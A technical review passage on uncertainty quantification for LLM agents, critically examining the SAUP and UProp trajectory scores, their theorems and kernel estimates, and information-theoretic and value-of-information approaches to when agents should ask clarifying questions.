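*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of the step uncertainties is never smaller than their maximum, which is never smaller than a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. The paper lists SAUP among the weighted averages, but SAUP's weights need not add up to 1. Doubling every weight in the equally weighted example gives a score of 1.12, which is above the maximum of 0.9. Lin and colleagues describe SAUP as a weighted sum, Σ wₙuₙ, which leaves out the squares and the division by N. Under that formula, with equal weights, ten steps at 0.2 would score five times as much as two steps at 0.2.

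The best argument for averaging is that it makes runs of different lengths comparable. With a sum, ten steps at 0.1 get a higher uncertainty score than a single step at 0.9. Extra steps that an agent takes to check its answer also raise the sum, although checking may make failure less likely. A sum would also accumulate uncertainty about which of several equally good wordings to use, which adds no risk.

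But if long runs do fail more often, an average discards useful information. A user could restore it by including the number of steps when converting the score into a probability of success. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, require such a conversion before they evaluate a score like SAUP's.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a geometric mean or a root mean square can be better than an arithmetic mean, partly because they are robust to outliers. This is true of the geometric mean when the outlier is high, but the root mean square is more sensitive to high values than the arithmetic mean, and so less robust to them. In the table, the step at 0.9 raises the root mean square to 0.56, while the geometric mean is 0.38. This sensitivity may well be an advantage, since one bad decision can ruin a run.

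Tayebati and colleagues go further in that direction, arguing that failures often come from a few critical episodes, such as a loop or a misread tool result, and that averaging over the whole run gives them too little weight. Their score combines the highest step risk with the mean risk of the riskiest k per cent of steps.

Suppose one 20-step run has a single step with an uncertainty of 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, while another has every step at 0.25. The root mean square is 0.22 for the first run and 0.25 for the second, so the second looks riskier. Averaging only the most uncertain 10% of steps reverses the order, giving 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Which order is right depends on whether the task is more likely to fail through one very uncertain step or many slightly uncertain ones.

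The maximum also depends more on run length than the table suggests. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a spike, about 10% of two-step runs contain at least one, compared with 40% of ten-step runs. Longer runs therefore tend to have higher maxima, even though the number of steps is not part of the rule.

### What the two versions leave open

The preprint's formula for U has two misprints, which the ACL version corrects. The missing minus sign does not affect the trajectory score, because SAUP squares each term. The product of probabilities would affect the score, because it gives confident steps higher uncertainty than unsure ones, and squaring does not change that order.

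The ACL version also changes the definition of U. The preprint averages over all tokens of the thought and action together, so a long thought can outweigh a short action. The ACL version averages the thought and the action separately, then adds the two averages. For a thought of 40 tokens with a surprise of 0.2 bits each and an action of 5 tokens with 1 bit each, the preprint's method gives 0.29 bits and the ACL version's gives 1.2 bits. Yet the result tables in the two versions are identical, so a reader cannot tell which definition produced them.

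Neither version explains how hidden states become weights. Zhao and colleagues write that the states "serve as situational weights", but a state is a category and the formula requires a number. The choice of numbers can change how runs rank. Suppose one run has two steps at U = 0.6, both on track, and another has two steps at U = 0.2, the first on track and the second highly deviated. If "on track" has a weight of 1 and "highly deviated" a weight of 3, the runs score 0.6 and 0.45. If the weight for "highly deviated" is 5 instead, the second run scores 0.72 and ranks as the riskier one.

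Several smaller details are also unclear:

- The text says that the hidden Markov model receives the two distances as a pair, but the printed algorithm adds them first. After adding, the model could not tell a run that drifts from the question from one whose observations do not fit its actions.
- The "inverse" of RoBERTa's score s could mean 1/s or 1 − s. Scores of 0.5 and 0.05 give distances of 2 and 20 under one reading, and 0.5 and 0.95 under the other.
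- Zhao and colleagues fit the hidden Markov model with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which normally works without labelled states, and do not explain how the hand-made labels enter.
- They add an "extra logical term" to the formula for numerical stability, but do not print it.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, had to choose some details themselves when they adapted SAUP to agents that use tools. They represent each text as a list of numbers and measure the distance between two texts by the angle between their lists. They had no labelled steps, so they fit a three-state model without them, order its states by average distance, and weight each step by the expected severity of its state.

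Bouchard and Chauhan also rescale the weights within each run to keep length from dominating the score. This removes differences in average weight between runs, which the original formula retains. If U is 0.2 at every step, the original formula scores a run with a weight of 2 at every step twice as high as a run with a weight of 1 at every step. After rescaling to the same average weight, the two runs score the same. Bouchard and Chauhan call their version "not a faithful reproduction" and do not treat its results as evidence for or against the original method.

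## How UProp splits uncertainty into new and inherited parts, and whether the derivation holds

In SAUP, Zhao and colleagues weight each step by how well the run seems to be going. Duan and colleagues instead use information theory to split the uncertainty of each decision into a part that is new at that step and a part inherited from earlier decisions. Their method, UProp, estimates both parts from repeated samples of the agent's behaviour. It needs no labelled runs, which they count as an advantage over SAUP, but it does need many samples. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* lists both among the resources that users of commercial models usually lack.

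### The split

Suppose an agent looking for `echo-love` begins by choosing, with even odds, between searching the disk and installing a package. If it plans to search the disk, its next command is `find` 90% of the time and `apt` 10% of the time. If it plans to install a package, the odds are the other way round. Someone who knows only the request would give each command a 50% chance, so the second decision has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who also knows the plan, 0.47 bits remain. The other 0.53 bits are the mutual information between the plan and the command:

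H(y₂ | x) = H(y₂ | y₁, x) + I(y₂; y₁ | x)

Here x is the request, and y₁ and y₂ are the two decisions. Duan and colleagues call the first term on the right the intrinsic uncertainty of the decision and the second its extrinsic uncertainty. For a decision at step t, the formula becomes

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where i runs from 1 to t − 1. Each term in the sum is what decision i reveals about decision t to someone who already knows the decisions in between. The equation is exact.

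Without its conditions, the sum can count the same information twice. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at step 1 and repeats the result at steps 2 and 3. Decision 3 has 1 bit of entropy, and either earlier decision is enough to predict it. The conditional sum is 1 bit, because decision 1 adds no information once decision 2 is known. The unconditional sum is 2 bits, even though it is supposed to be part of decision 3's 1 bit of entropy. The preprint's appendix derives the conditional version, but the main text first prints an unconditional sum and then equates the two.

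Duan and colleagues also describe the two parts as variances. The first is the variance of a decision given its history, averaged over histories. The second is the variance of the average decision across histories. This variance split is a separate identity from the entropy one, and it applies to numbers. UProp uses the entropy version because commands can't be averaged.

Duan and colleagues leave observations out of the split by assuming that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same decisions always produce the same observations. The assumption is reasonable for a Linux machine that starts every run in the same state, but not for a live search engine or a human user.

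Suppose a booking agent always asks whether the customer wants a window or an aisle seat, the customer picks at random, and the agent books that seat. The booking has 1 bit of entropy. None of it comes from the agent's earlier decisions, because the agent always asks the same question. UProp samples after the agent has read the answer, when the booking is certain, so it would measure no intrinsic uncertainty either, and the bit would appear in neither part. Oh and colleagues, whose example is a flight-booking agent, include observations and users in their model of a run.

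### Why the inherited part is expensive

The intrinsic part is easy to estimate because it requires only samples of the next decision after a given history. Any of the per-step methods will work, and UProp uses predictive entropy.

The extrinsic part depends on p(yₜ | x), the probability of a decision averaged over every history that could come before it. A language model gives only the probability after one particular history. With ten possible commands at each step, an agent would have ten possible histories before step 2 and ten million before step 8. Duan and colleagues show that the computation needed to find the exact mutual information between two steps grows as |A|^Δ, where |A| is the number of possible actions and Δ is the number of steps in between. For an agent that writes free text, |A| is already enormous.

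Sampling does not help if the agent has to continue from every sample. Ten alternatives at each of eight steps would produce 100 million runs, and each would need its own copy of the machine, because commands change files.

UProp follows up only one alternative per step:

1. Draw N alternatives for the next decision, given the history so far.
2. Choose one of them at random, carry it out and read the observation.
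3. Repeat until the agent gives its final answer.
4. Do all of this Z times.

By default, Z and N are both 10. A run of eight steps takes 80 model outputs, so ten runs take 800, compared with eight for an agent that does the task once. The number of outputs now grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Duan and colleagues write that they select the alternative "by probability", which could mean choosing evenly among the N alternatives or weighting each one by its probability. The alternatives are already sampled from the model's distribution, so an even choice preserves that distribution, while weighting them again would distort it. If one command has a probability of 80% and its only rival 20%, ten samples will typically contain eight of the first and two of the second. An even choice among those ten picks the likelier command 80% of the time. A weighted choice picks it 94% of the time,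 so the runs would no longer represent what the agent usually does.

### From mutual information to a distance between commands

For a run in which the agent took action yₜ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ at the previous step, UProp replaces the mutual information with a pointwise version:

PMI = Σ p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾, x) ln [p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾, x) / p(yₜ | x)]

The sum runs over possible decisions yₜ and measures how far the earlier action moved their probabilities. In the example with two plans, the plan to search the disk moves the odds from 50–50 to 90–10, which gives 0.53 bits. Averaging this quantity over all possible earlier actions gives the mutual information.

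The probability above the line is available from the samples. The one below it is the expensive average over histories, for which Duan and colleagues substitute

p̂(yₜ | x) = Σₙ p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾, x) K(dₙ)

K(d) = [(1/√(2π)) exp(−d²/2)]ᴺ

Here dₙ is the distance between the nth alternative at the previous step and the action that the agent took. K is a kernel, a function that gives most weight to alternatives close to that action. The exponent N makes it sharper, so that distant alternatives count for very little. Substituting p̂ into the formula for the PMI gives the estimate that UProp uses:

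PMI ≈ −ln Σₙ K(dₙ)

The more the alternatives at the earlier step differed from the action taken, the smaller the sum and the larger the estimate.

UProp measures the distance between actions by comparing their text character by character, and it ignores the reasoning that precedes them. Duan and colleagues argue that the action largely represents the decision, that actions are short, and that comparing them with a second language model would take too much computation at this number of samples. But similar text can have very different effects. In a demonstration they give their agents, `Search[High Plains]` returns only a note that the name refers to one of two regions, while `Search[High Plains (United States)]` returns the elevations needed to answer the question. If distances run from 0 to 1, these two actions are about 0.3 apart, and the kernel gives the pair 64% of the weight of two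 identical actions.

### The two theorems

Duan and colleagues support the method with two convergence results.

A run's total uncertainty is the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainty of all its steps. Theorem 1 states that the average of this total over Z runs converges to H(P), the entropy of a whole run, as Z grows. The proof requires independent runs and exact PMI values, in addition to the deterministic environment.

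Theorem 2 states that the kernel estimate of the PMI converges to the true PMI as the number of alternatives N grows. It assumes local smoothness, meaning that a small enough change in the earlier decision changes the probabilities of the next one only slightly.

Neither theorem is true as printed.

### Counting the same uncertainty twice

The proof of Theorem 1 first shows that the intrinsic and extrinsic terms of a step average to H(yₜ | x), the entropy of that decision for someone who knows only the request. This is correct if the PMI values are exact. The proof then equates the sum of these entropies with the entropy of the run:

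Σₜ H(yₜ | x) = H(P)

The entropies of the individual decisions add up to the entropy of the whole run only when the decisions are independent. If an agent tosses a fair coin at step 1 and copies the result at step 2, there are two possible runs, each with probability one half, so the run has 1 bit of entropy. Each decision on its own also has 1 bit, so the sum is 2 bits. If the run had 20 steps and the agent copied the result at every step after the first, the run would still have 1 bit, but the sum would be 20.

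The preprint's main text gives the correct formula for H(P), in which the probability of each decision depends on all the earlier ones. By that formula, the entropy of the run is the sum of the intrinsic terms alone, so adding the extrinsic terms overstates it by exactly their sum. In the coin example, the first step's intrinsic uncertainty already includes the run's only bit of entropy, and the second step's extrinsic uncertainty counts that bit again. Oh and colleagues avoid this double counting by building the total for a run from conditional terms.

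Counting the same bit more than once may still be sensible if the aim is to measure risk. An agent that tosses the coin once and then does the same thing whatever the result has 1 bit of entropy over its run, as does the agent that copies its coin at all 20 steps. But the sum is 20 bits for the agent that copies and 1 bit for the other. A user could reasonably worry more about an early guess that affects every later step. That would be an argument for the sum as a measure of influence, but it would need evidence that influential guesses cause failures, which Theorem 1 does not provide.

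### An estimate without the current decision

The formula for p̂ uses the same probability, p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾, x), for every alternative n, so it factors out of the sum and cancels with the same term in the numerator. The final estimate therefore does not contain yₜ, only the distances between the earlier alternatives.

Suppose that at step 1 an agent produces two very different commands equally often, so that of ten samples, five match the chosen action and five are at a distance of 1 from it. UProp's estimate of the inherited uncertainty is 7.57 nats, whether the second decision copies the first or is unrelated to it. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The true value is 0.69 nats if the second decision is a copy and 0 if it is unrelated.

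This happens because UProp samples ten alternatives at each step but carries out only one, so a single run contains no information about what the agent would have done after the other nine. The ten runs together do contain some of that information, because they take different early actions, but UProp computes each run's estimate separately and doesn't use it.

One could estimate p(yₜ | x) more directly from the same runs by averaging the decision's probability after each of the ten histories. This takes ten evaluations per decision, so sampling can avoid the exponential computation needed to follow every path. The estimate would be rough, because a command that fits one history may be almost impossible after the others. Because one of the ten histories is the decision's own, the estimated PMI could never exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The model's provider would also have to return probabilities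 for text that the user supplies, which many do not.

#### A large constant

Duan and colleagues write that an earlier decision with only one possible outcome introduces no uncertainty into later ones, but the printed formula gives about 6.9 nats for ten identical samples. At a distance of 0, the kernel is (1/√(2π))¹⁰, or about 0.0001. The ten kernel values sum to about 0.001, and −ln 0.001 is about 6.9.

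The estimate can reach at most 9.2 nats, when the other nine alternatives are all very far from the chosen action. So it always contains a constant of 6.9 nats, and the samples can add at most 2.3 nats.

Each step adds one such estimate for every earlier step. The extrinsic part is therefore at least 6.9 nats at step 2 and at least 27.5 at step 5, even for an agent whose decisions are independent. Duan and colleagues report that the extrinsic share is small in the first few steps and dominates the later ones, which they take as a sign of propagation's importance. The constant would push the extrinsic share up in later steps even without any propagation.

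It also breaks Theorem 2, because the sharpness of the kernel equals the number of samples, N. With 100 identical samples, the estimate is 87 nats, and it keeps growing as N increases. The theorem still fails if the sharpness is held at 1, because the formula adds up the kernel values without dividing by N, so the estimate falls as N grows. Ten identical samples would then give −1.4 nats, although the PMI as defined here cannot be negative.

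The theorem would still be false without the constant. If the second decision doesn't depend on the first, the smoothness assumption holds exactly, because changing the first decision leaves the second's probabilities unchanged. The true PMI between the two decisions is then zero, but the estimate still varies with how spread out the first step's samples were.

For text, the assumption also constrains very little. Two different commands differ by at least one character, so a small enough neighbourhood around a command contains only that command, and the condition holds automatically. A neighbourhood wide enough to include other commands would also include pairs like the two High Plains searches, which would lead an agent to do quite different things.

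#### A corrected kernel

Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, re-implemented UProp as a baseline. Their paper dates from November 2026 and cites the 2025 preprint. They average the kernel over the samples where Duan and colleagues add it up:

PMIₜ = −ln [(1/S) Σₛ κ(dₛ)]

S is the number of alternatives, again ten, and κ is the kernel. If κ equals 1 at a distance of 0, ten identical samples now give 0, as they should. Five matching and five distant samples give 0.69 nats, which is correct for the agent that copies its first decision.

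The corrected estimate is still wrong for the agent whose second decision ignores the first. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe it as a measure of how unusual the chosen action is among the sampled alternatives, which is accurate and weaker than the original claim. When different actions are far apart, the estimate is close to the surprise of the earlier decision, and its average is close to that decision's entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy. The estimate therefore assigns every later decision the most uncertainty it could inherit, even if it inherits less.

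Vazhentsev and colleagues also state that the extrinsic uncertainty at step t is the sum of the PMI values of all earlier steps. In an eight-step run, the scatter at step 1 therefore counts seven times and the scatter at step 7 counts once.

### What the normalisation does

A run of two steps has one extrinsic term, and a run of eight has 28. Duan and colleagues recognise that longer runs would get higher totals for this reason alone, so they divide each run's total by

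λ = Σₜ (1 + EUₜ/IUₜ)

where IUₜ and EUₜ are the intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainty of step t. Writing Hₜ for their sum, each term of λ equals Hₜ/IUₜ, and the score of a run is

Σₜ Hₜ / Σₜ (Hₜ/IUₜ)

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the intrinsic uncertainties, with the step totals Hₜ as weights, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest intrinsic uncertainty in the run. The extrinsic part affects only the weights. If every step has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.5, the score is 0.5, however much uncertainty the steps inherit.

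In a run of two steps with intrinsic uncertainties of 1.0 and 0.5 and no extrinsic uncertainty, the score is the ordinary average, 1.5/2 = 0.75. If the second step inherits 1.5 of extrinsic uncertainty, the step totals become 1.0 and 2.0. The score then falls to 3/(1 + 4) = 0.60, because the inherited uncertainty moves weight to the step with the lower intrinsic uncertainty. If the two intrinsic values are swapped, the same 1.5 raises the score from 0.75 to 0.86.

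The effect is worst when an agent makes an uncertain choice early and then proceeds confidently, which is the situation UProp was meant for. Suppose three steps have intrinsic uncertainties of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1 nats. At the first step, half of the ten samples match the chosen action and half are at a distance of 1. At the second, all ten samples are identical.

| Estimate of inherited uncertainty | Extrinsic part at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
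|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 |
| Averaged kernel | 0, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Kernel as printed | 0, 7.57, 14.46 | 0.13 |

Both versions of UProp make this run look safer than a plain average does. Vazhentsev and colleagues correct the kernel but keep the same normalisation, so the problem remains.

A harmonic mean is also very sensitive to low values. In the example of the copied coin, the second step has no intrinsic uncertainty, so calculating λ involves dividing by zero. As that step's intrinsic uncertainty approaches zero, so does the normalised score of the run, even though the run has 1 bit of entropy and the sum in Theorem 1 gives 2 bits. Theorem 1 does not cover the normalised score, since Duan and colleagues introduce λ after the proof.

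The remaining score is an average that favours late steps. When the intrinsic values are small compared with 6.9 nats, the constant weights steps 2, 3 and 4 in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3 and gives the first step almost no weight. This resembles the position weights in SAUP-P. UProp beat simple averages in most of the tests that Duan and colleagues ran, but late steps may well be more informative in those tasks, which would explain the result without any propagation of uncertainty.

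### The uncertainty of one answer

A user usually wants to know whether to trust a particular answer, so by default UProp averages the scores of only those sampled runs that end in the same answer the agent gives when it always chooses the most likely next token.

Suppose an agent counts the files in a directory and answers 220. Of ten sampled runs, six also end with 220 and four end with other numbers. UProp averages the scores of the six and drops the four, so their disagreement does not affect the score. An answer that one run in ten reproduces could get the same score as one that all ten reproduce. If no run reproduces the answer, there is nothing to average, and the preprint gives no rule for that case.

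The disagreement between runs is useful evidence, because if a task has one correct answer and the runs split evenly between two, at least half of them are wrong. The entropy of the final answer, given only the request, measures this disagreement. Under UProp's split, that entropy is the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainty of the last decision. It can be estimated by counting the answers in the ten runs that UProp has already collected, without a kernel or mutual information. If the four other runs all answered 221, the estimate would be 0.97 bits. Longer answers would first have to be grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

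### Whether inherited uncertainty is missing knowledge

Duan and colleagues equate extrinsic uncertainty with "knowledge uncertainty", another name for epistemic uncertainty. The formulas look alike because both are mutual information involving an output, but the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty pairs the output with the model's parameters, while UProp pairs it with the agent's earlier decisions.

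Extrinsic uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same quantity. A single fixed model has zero epistemic uncertainty by the standard definition, but its extrinsic uncertainty can still be large. For example, the agent with two plans has one set of parameters and an extrinsic uncertainty of 0.53 bits.

Duan and colleagues justify the name by noting that uncertainty about a decision falls as earlier decisions become known. But those earlier decisions are the agent's own and are already in its history, so only the intrinsic part is left when it makes its next decision. The extrinsic part describes how differently the run might have gone, which can be a reason to distrust the result, but it does not identify a fact that the agent should look up.

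Extrinsic uncertainty can be large even when the agent isn't missing any knowledge. Suppose an agent knows two commands that find a file equally well, picks one at random, and then has to read the output in that command's format. The second decision depends heavily on the first, even though either command would have worked.

Missing knowledge can also leave both parts at zero. If an agent misreads the empty result of `which echo-love` the same way in all ten runs, it reaches the same wrong answer each time. Its decisions never vary, so there is no intrinsic uncertainty at any step and no mutual information between steps. The constant in the printed formula would make the extrinsic part large, but the normalised score would still be close to zero because it can't exceed the highest intrinsic uncertainty in the run.

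In some runs, extrinsic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, an agent that does not know which of two directories holds a file may guess, and its later commands will depend on the guess. Listing both directories would remove this uncertainty. But UProp does not distinguish this run from one in which the agent chose freely between two good methods and had nothing to find out.

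## Theories in which the agent can also reduce its uncertainty

An agent that does not know which of two directories holds a file can list both and find out. Neither SAUP nor UProp has a term for what the agent learns this way. In *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*, Oh and colleagues object that existing methods let every step add to a run's uncertainty, although a real agent can reduce it by asking the user, searching a database or checking a fact. The first version, from February 2026, proposed a trajectory score that can fall as well as rise. The revised version, which appeared at ACL 2026, moved that score to an appendix and devoted more of the main text to the practical difficulties of measuring an agent's uncertainty.

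### Actions, observations and the environment

In this model, a run starts from a task specification E₀, such as handling flight bookings, and a user's request O₀. At each step the agent takes an action Aᵢ, which may be a question, a tool call or a thought. The environment's state then changes to Eᵢ by a fixed rule, and the agent receives an observation Oᵢ. The state includes the conversation log, which the agent can read, and the airline's database, which the agent can see only through its tools.

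The uncertainty U of the whole run is then

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

The total uncertainty covers the request, the agent's choices, and whatever users and tools send back. Lin and colleagues' chain rule has the same action and observation terms but treats the starting point as known, so it has no term for the request. The observation term also covers the customer's random choice of a window or aisle seat, which UProp leaves out.

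U can be entropy or the surprise of one particular run, because both obey a chain rule. The formula no longer holds exactly for length-normalised scores, because the average surprise per token at each step doesn't add up to the average for the whole run.

### What sums, maxima and averages leave out

For a single question with a single answer, the formula reduces to U(O₀) + U(A₁ | O₀), and most methods estimate only the second term. When a model reasons in several steps without tools or users, the observation terms disappear, and leaving out the uncertainty of the request gives the sum of the step uncertainties. Oh and colleagues place the maximum and the weighted average in the same scheme, although strictly speaking these are lower bounds on the total, not special cases of it.

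Research on models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning uses the same rules. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct amounts to adding their surprises, and taking the lowest probability amounts to taking the largest surprise.

Oh and colleagues require a good trajectory score to be lower, on average, for runs with higher rewards. This requirement is weak. Suppose every successful run scores 0.5, while nine failed runs score 0.4 and a tenth scores 3.0. The failed runs average 0.66, so the score meets the requirement even though its AUROC is only 0.1.

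Oh and colleagues object to sums because even a useful question can only raise the total. They acknowledge that an average can fall after a question, but it also falls after any predictable step, whether or not the agent has learned anything. In their example, a customer has not fully specified what they want. One agent searches for flights and then reasons its way to a choice, while another searches and then asks the customer. They expect the first agent to be more confident and the second to succeed more often. If so, a score based on confidence would rank the wrong agent higher. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Agents built on reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when the researchers increased the models' reasoning effort.

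### Four possible dates

Asking can reduce the agent's uncertainty about the task without contradicting the chain rule, which here applies to the entropy of the run.

Suppose customers always send the same request, to move a flight to next week, and are equally likely to want any of four dates. The agent always asks which date they want, so its question adds no entropy. The customer's answer adds 2 bits of entropy because all four dates are equally likely. It also reduces the agent's uncertainty about the date from 2 bits to zero.

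The entropy of a run can never fall as steps are added, because the entropy of each new action or observation is at least zero. The doubt about the task is a different quantity, H(G | h), where G is the user's goal and h is the history so far. If O is the answer to a question already in the history, the two are connected by

H(O | h) = I(O; G | h) + H(O | G, h)

The left side is the entropy the answer adds to the run. I(O; G | h) is the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the goal. The remaining term measures whatever else was unpredictable about the answer. It can't be negative, so the answer adds at least as much entropy to the run as it removes, on average, from the uncertainty about the goal. If customers also choose at random between "Friday" and "Friday, please", the answer adds 3 bits to the run but still removes only 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal.

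The table compares three agents. It assumes that the airline's system accepts every booking with the same confirmation message.

| Agent | Entropy of the run | Doubt about the date when booking | Correct bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then books the date given | 2 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Picks one of the dates at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| Always books the earliest date | 0 bits | 2 bits | 25% |

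The run's entropy is the same for the agent that asks and the agent that guesses at random, and it is lowest for an agent that is wrong three times out of four. Uncertainty about the date, however, distinguishes the agent that asks from the other two.

Asking a question reduces the agent's doubt about the task on average, but a particular answer can raise it. Suppose the agent assigns Friday a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among three other dates, which gives a doubt of 0.63 bits. If it asks whether the customer wants Friday and the answer is no, three equally likely dates remain and the doubt rises to 1.58 bits. But nine times in ten the answer is yes and the doubt falls to zero, so the average doubt after the question is 0.16 bits. Even the unexpected "no" helps the agent, because it would otherwise have booked the wrong day.

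Knowing the goal does not guarantee success either. An agent that knows the customer's travel date can still select the wrong flight, or the flight might be full. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates uncertainty about the user from uncertainty about the world, and uses both to decide whether an agent should act, ask the user or check with a tool. The agent needs to know the source of its uncertainty as well as the amount, because it has to ask the customer which date they want but check the airline's database for a free seat. A single trained model writes the queries for both the user and the tools.

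### When a step lowers the total

Oh and colleagues try to combine increases and reductions in one score, which they call a conditional uncertainty reduction process. It sorts each action by two criteria:

- An action is interactive if it gathers information from a tool or asks the user something. Thinking, changing a database and giving the user a final report are not interactive.
- An action is evidential if it is grounded in the conversation and the rules of the task. A tool call with an invented booking number would fail this test.

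An action that meets both criteria changes the total by

−I(Oᵢ; O₀ | rest of the history)

Any other action adds its own uncertainty and that of the resulting observation, as in the chain rule. Oh and colleagues write this sum as the action's uncertainty multiplied by a factor. The factor divides by that same uncertainty, so it is undefined when the agent is certain what to do, unless the multiplication and division are cancelled first.

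Under the intended reading, the score works well in the example with four dates. The run starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which date the customer wants, and the customer's answer removes both. The agent that asks ends at 0 bits, the agent that always books the earliest date ends at 2, and the agent that picks at random ends at 4.

The printed formula does not give these results. It measures what the observation reveals about the request, O₀, which the agent has already read. All customers in the example send the same words, so O₀ has no entropy and the reduction is zero. The agent that asks therefore gets the same total as the agent that always books the earliest date. Treating the date as part of the task specification, E₀, would not help, because the formula only counts reductions in uncertainty about O₀.

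The formula needs the user's goal in place of the request. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define the expected value of a question Q in this way:

I(G; A | Q, x) = E[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)]

Here x is the conversation so far, A is the answer, and E is the average over possible answers. For the question about the date, this is 2 bits. Deng and colleagues note that nobody can compute the quantity exactly for open-ended goals and answers. They train a model to ask questions by rewarding it for how much each exchange raises the probability of the true goal, averaged over the goal's tokens. Computing this reward requires the true goal, which is known for the simulated customers in training but not in a real conversation, so the reward cannot serve as a trajectory score.

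#### What the analysis proves

Lemma 1 of Oh and colleagues gives the lowest and highest values that their score can take. The score is lowest if every step before the last is both interactive and evidential:

H(E₀, O₀) − Σᵢ I(Oᵢ; O₀ | rest of the history) + H(A_T | E_T₋₁, O_T₋₁)

The sum covers all steps before the last, and the final term is the uncertainty of the last action. The score is highest when no step counts as reducing uncertainty, and it then equals the entropy of the whole run. Both limits follow from the definition, because reductions are at most zero and ordinary contributions are at least zero. The lemma does not show that runs with higher scores fail more often.

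The chain rule for mutual information also implies that the total reduction from the agent's questions cannot exceed the initial uncertainty of the request, so the exact score never falls below zero. Estimates of these terms could easily push the score below zero, for instance by counting the same reduction twice when the agent rephrases a question.

#### What remains a sketch

Oh and colleagues outline how a developer might build the score, but they do not test it. They suggest that a language model could judge whether each action is interactive and evidential, and give example prompts. The prompt for evidentiality allows the answer "uncertain", which the formula cannot use.

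That judgement can determine whether a step lowers or raises the total uncertainty. Suppose an action has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and the observation adds 2 bits of uncertainty but carries 2 bits of information. The step lowers the total by 2 bits if the judge accepts it and raises the total by 3 bits if the judge rejects it.

The categories also don't always reflect which actions are informative. Oh and colleagues class an attempt to book a flight as non-interactive because it changes the database. But if the attempt fails, the agent learns that the flight is full or that a detail is missing. In Deng and colleagues' set-up, the results of tool calls show the model that it should ask the customer a question.

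The observation term is hard to estimate because the agent does not control its users. In tests with simulated customers on τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues found that the agent's estimates of the unpredictability of a customer's messages differed markedly from the true values.

### Several right actions

A step may have high entropy because the agent does not know what to do or because several actions would work, and entropy alone is not enough to tell which. Oh and colleagues list this among their open problems.

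*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot that has to put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either. Entropy across its sampled plans is much higher than on other tasks, even when each plan is quite definite. A measure of the uncertainty around the selected plan alone rises only modestly. When the robot used the second measure to decide how long to act before planning again, it made 14.7% fewer decisions and its success rate stayed at 75%.

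One remedy is to merge equivalent actions before computing entropy, as semantic entropy does with sentences. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) does this for programs that play video games with 15 possible actions. The researchers copy the game's state, try each action from it, and compare what happens during that action and the next four moves, in which the player does nothing. They treat actions with identical results as one and add their probabilities.

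This requires an environment that can be copied and replayed, which rules out a live booking system or a human customer. The method also merges only actions with the same immediate result. Moving the left pot first leaves the kitchen in a different state from moving the right pot first, so the method would treat the two actions as different although both are correct. Merging them would require knowing that the task is equally likely to succeed after either one, which is close to what a trajectory score is meant to estimate.

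### The value of asking

Decision theorists have studied how to act on incomplete information since the 1960s. Their standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it keeps a belief (a probability for each possible state) and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. It chooses actions for the rewards they are likely to bring. In this theory, asking a question is an action like any other, and it is useful if the answer leads to better decisions.

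That benefit is the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents as follows.

1. For each possible action, average its value over everything the user might want, weighted by the agent's belief. The highest average, V(b), is the value of acting now.
2. For each possible answer to a question, update the belief and find the best action again. Average these values over the possible answers to get V_post.
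3. The value of the question is V_post − V(b). Ask if this is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose booking the wrong one of the four dates costs the customer $200, and answering a question takes $2 worth of their time. An agent that guesses has an expected loss of 0.75 × $200 = $150, so the question is worth $150 and the agent should ask it. Now suppose that changes are free and correcting a wrong date takes $1 worth of the customer's time. The question still provides 2 bits of information, but the expected loss from guessing is only $0.75, which is less than the $2 it takes to answer, so the agent should book a date and let the customer correct it if it's wrong.

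Information gain can also favour the wrong question. If the customer has a slight preference among 16 seats, asking about the seat would provide 4 bits and asking about the date only 2, but a wrong date does far more harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize information gain for this reason. They also count the user's corrections as part of the value of acting, so a booking that the customer can correct helps the agent learn what they want. Under Oh and colleagues' categories, the same booking would be a step that adds uncertainty.

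Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that kept asking until their stated confidence reached a threshold.

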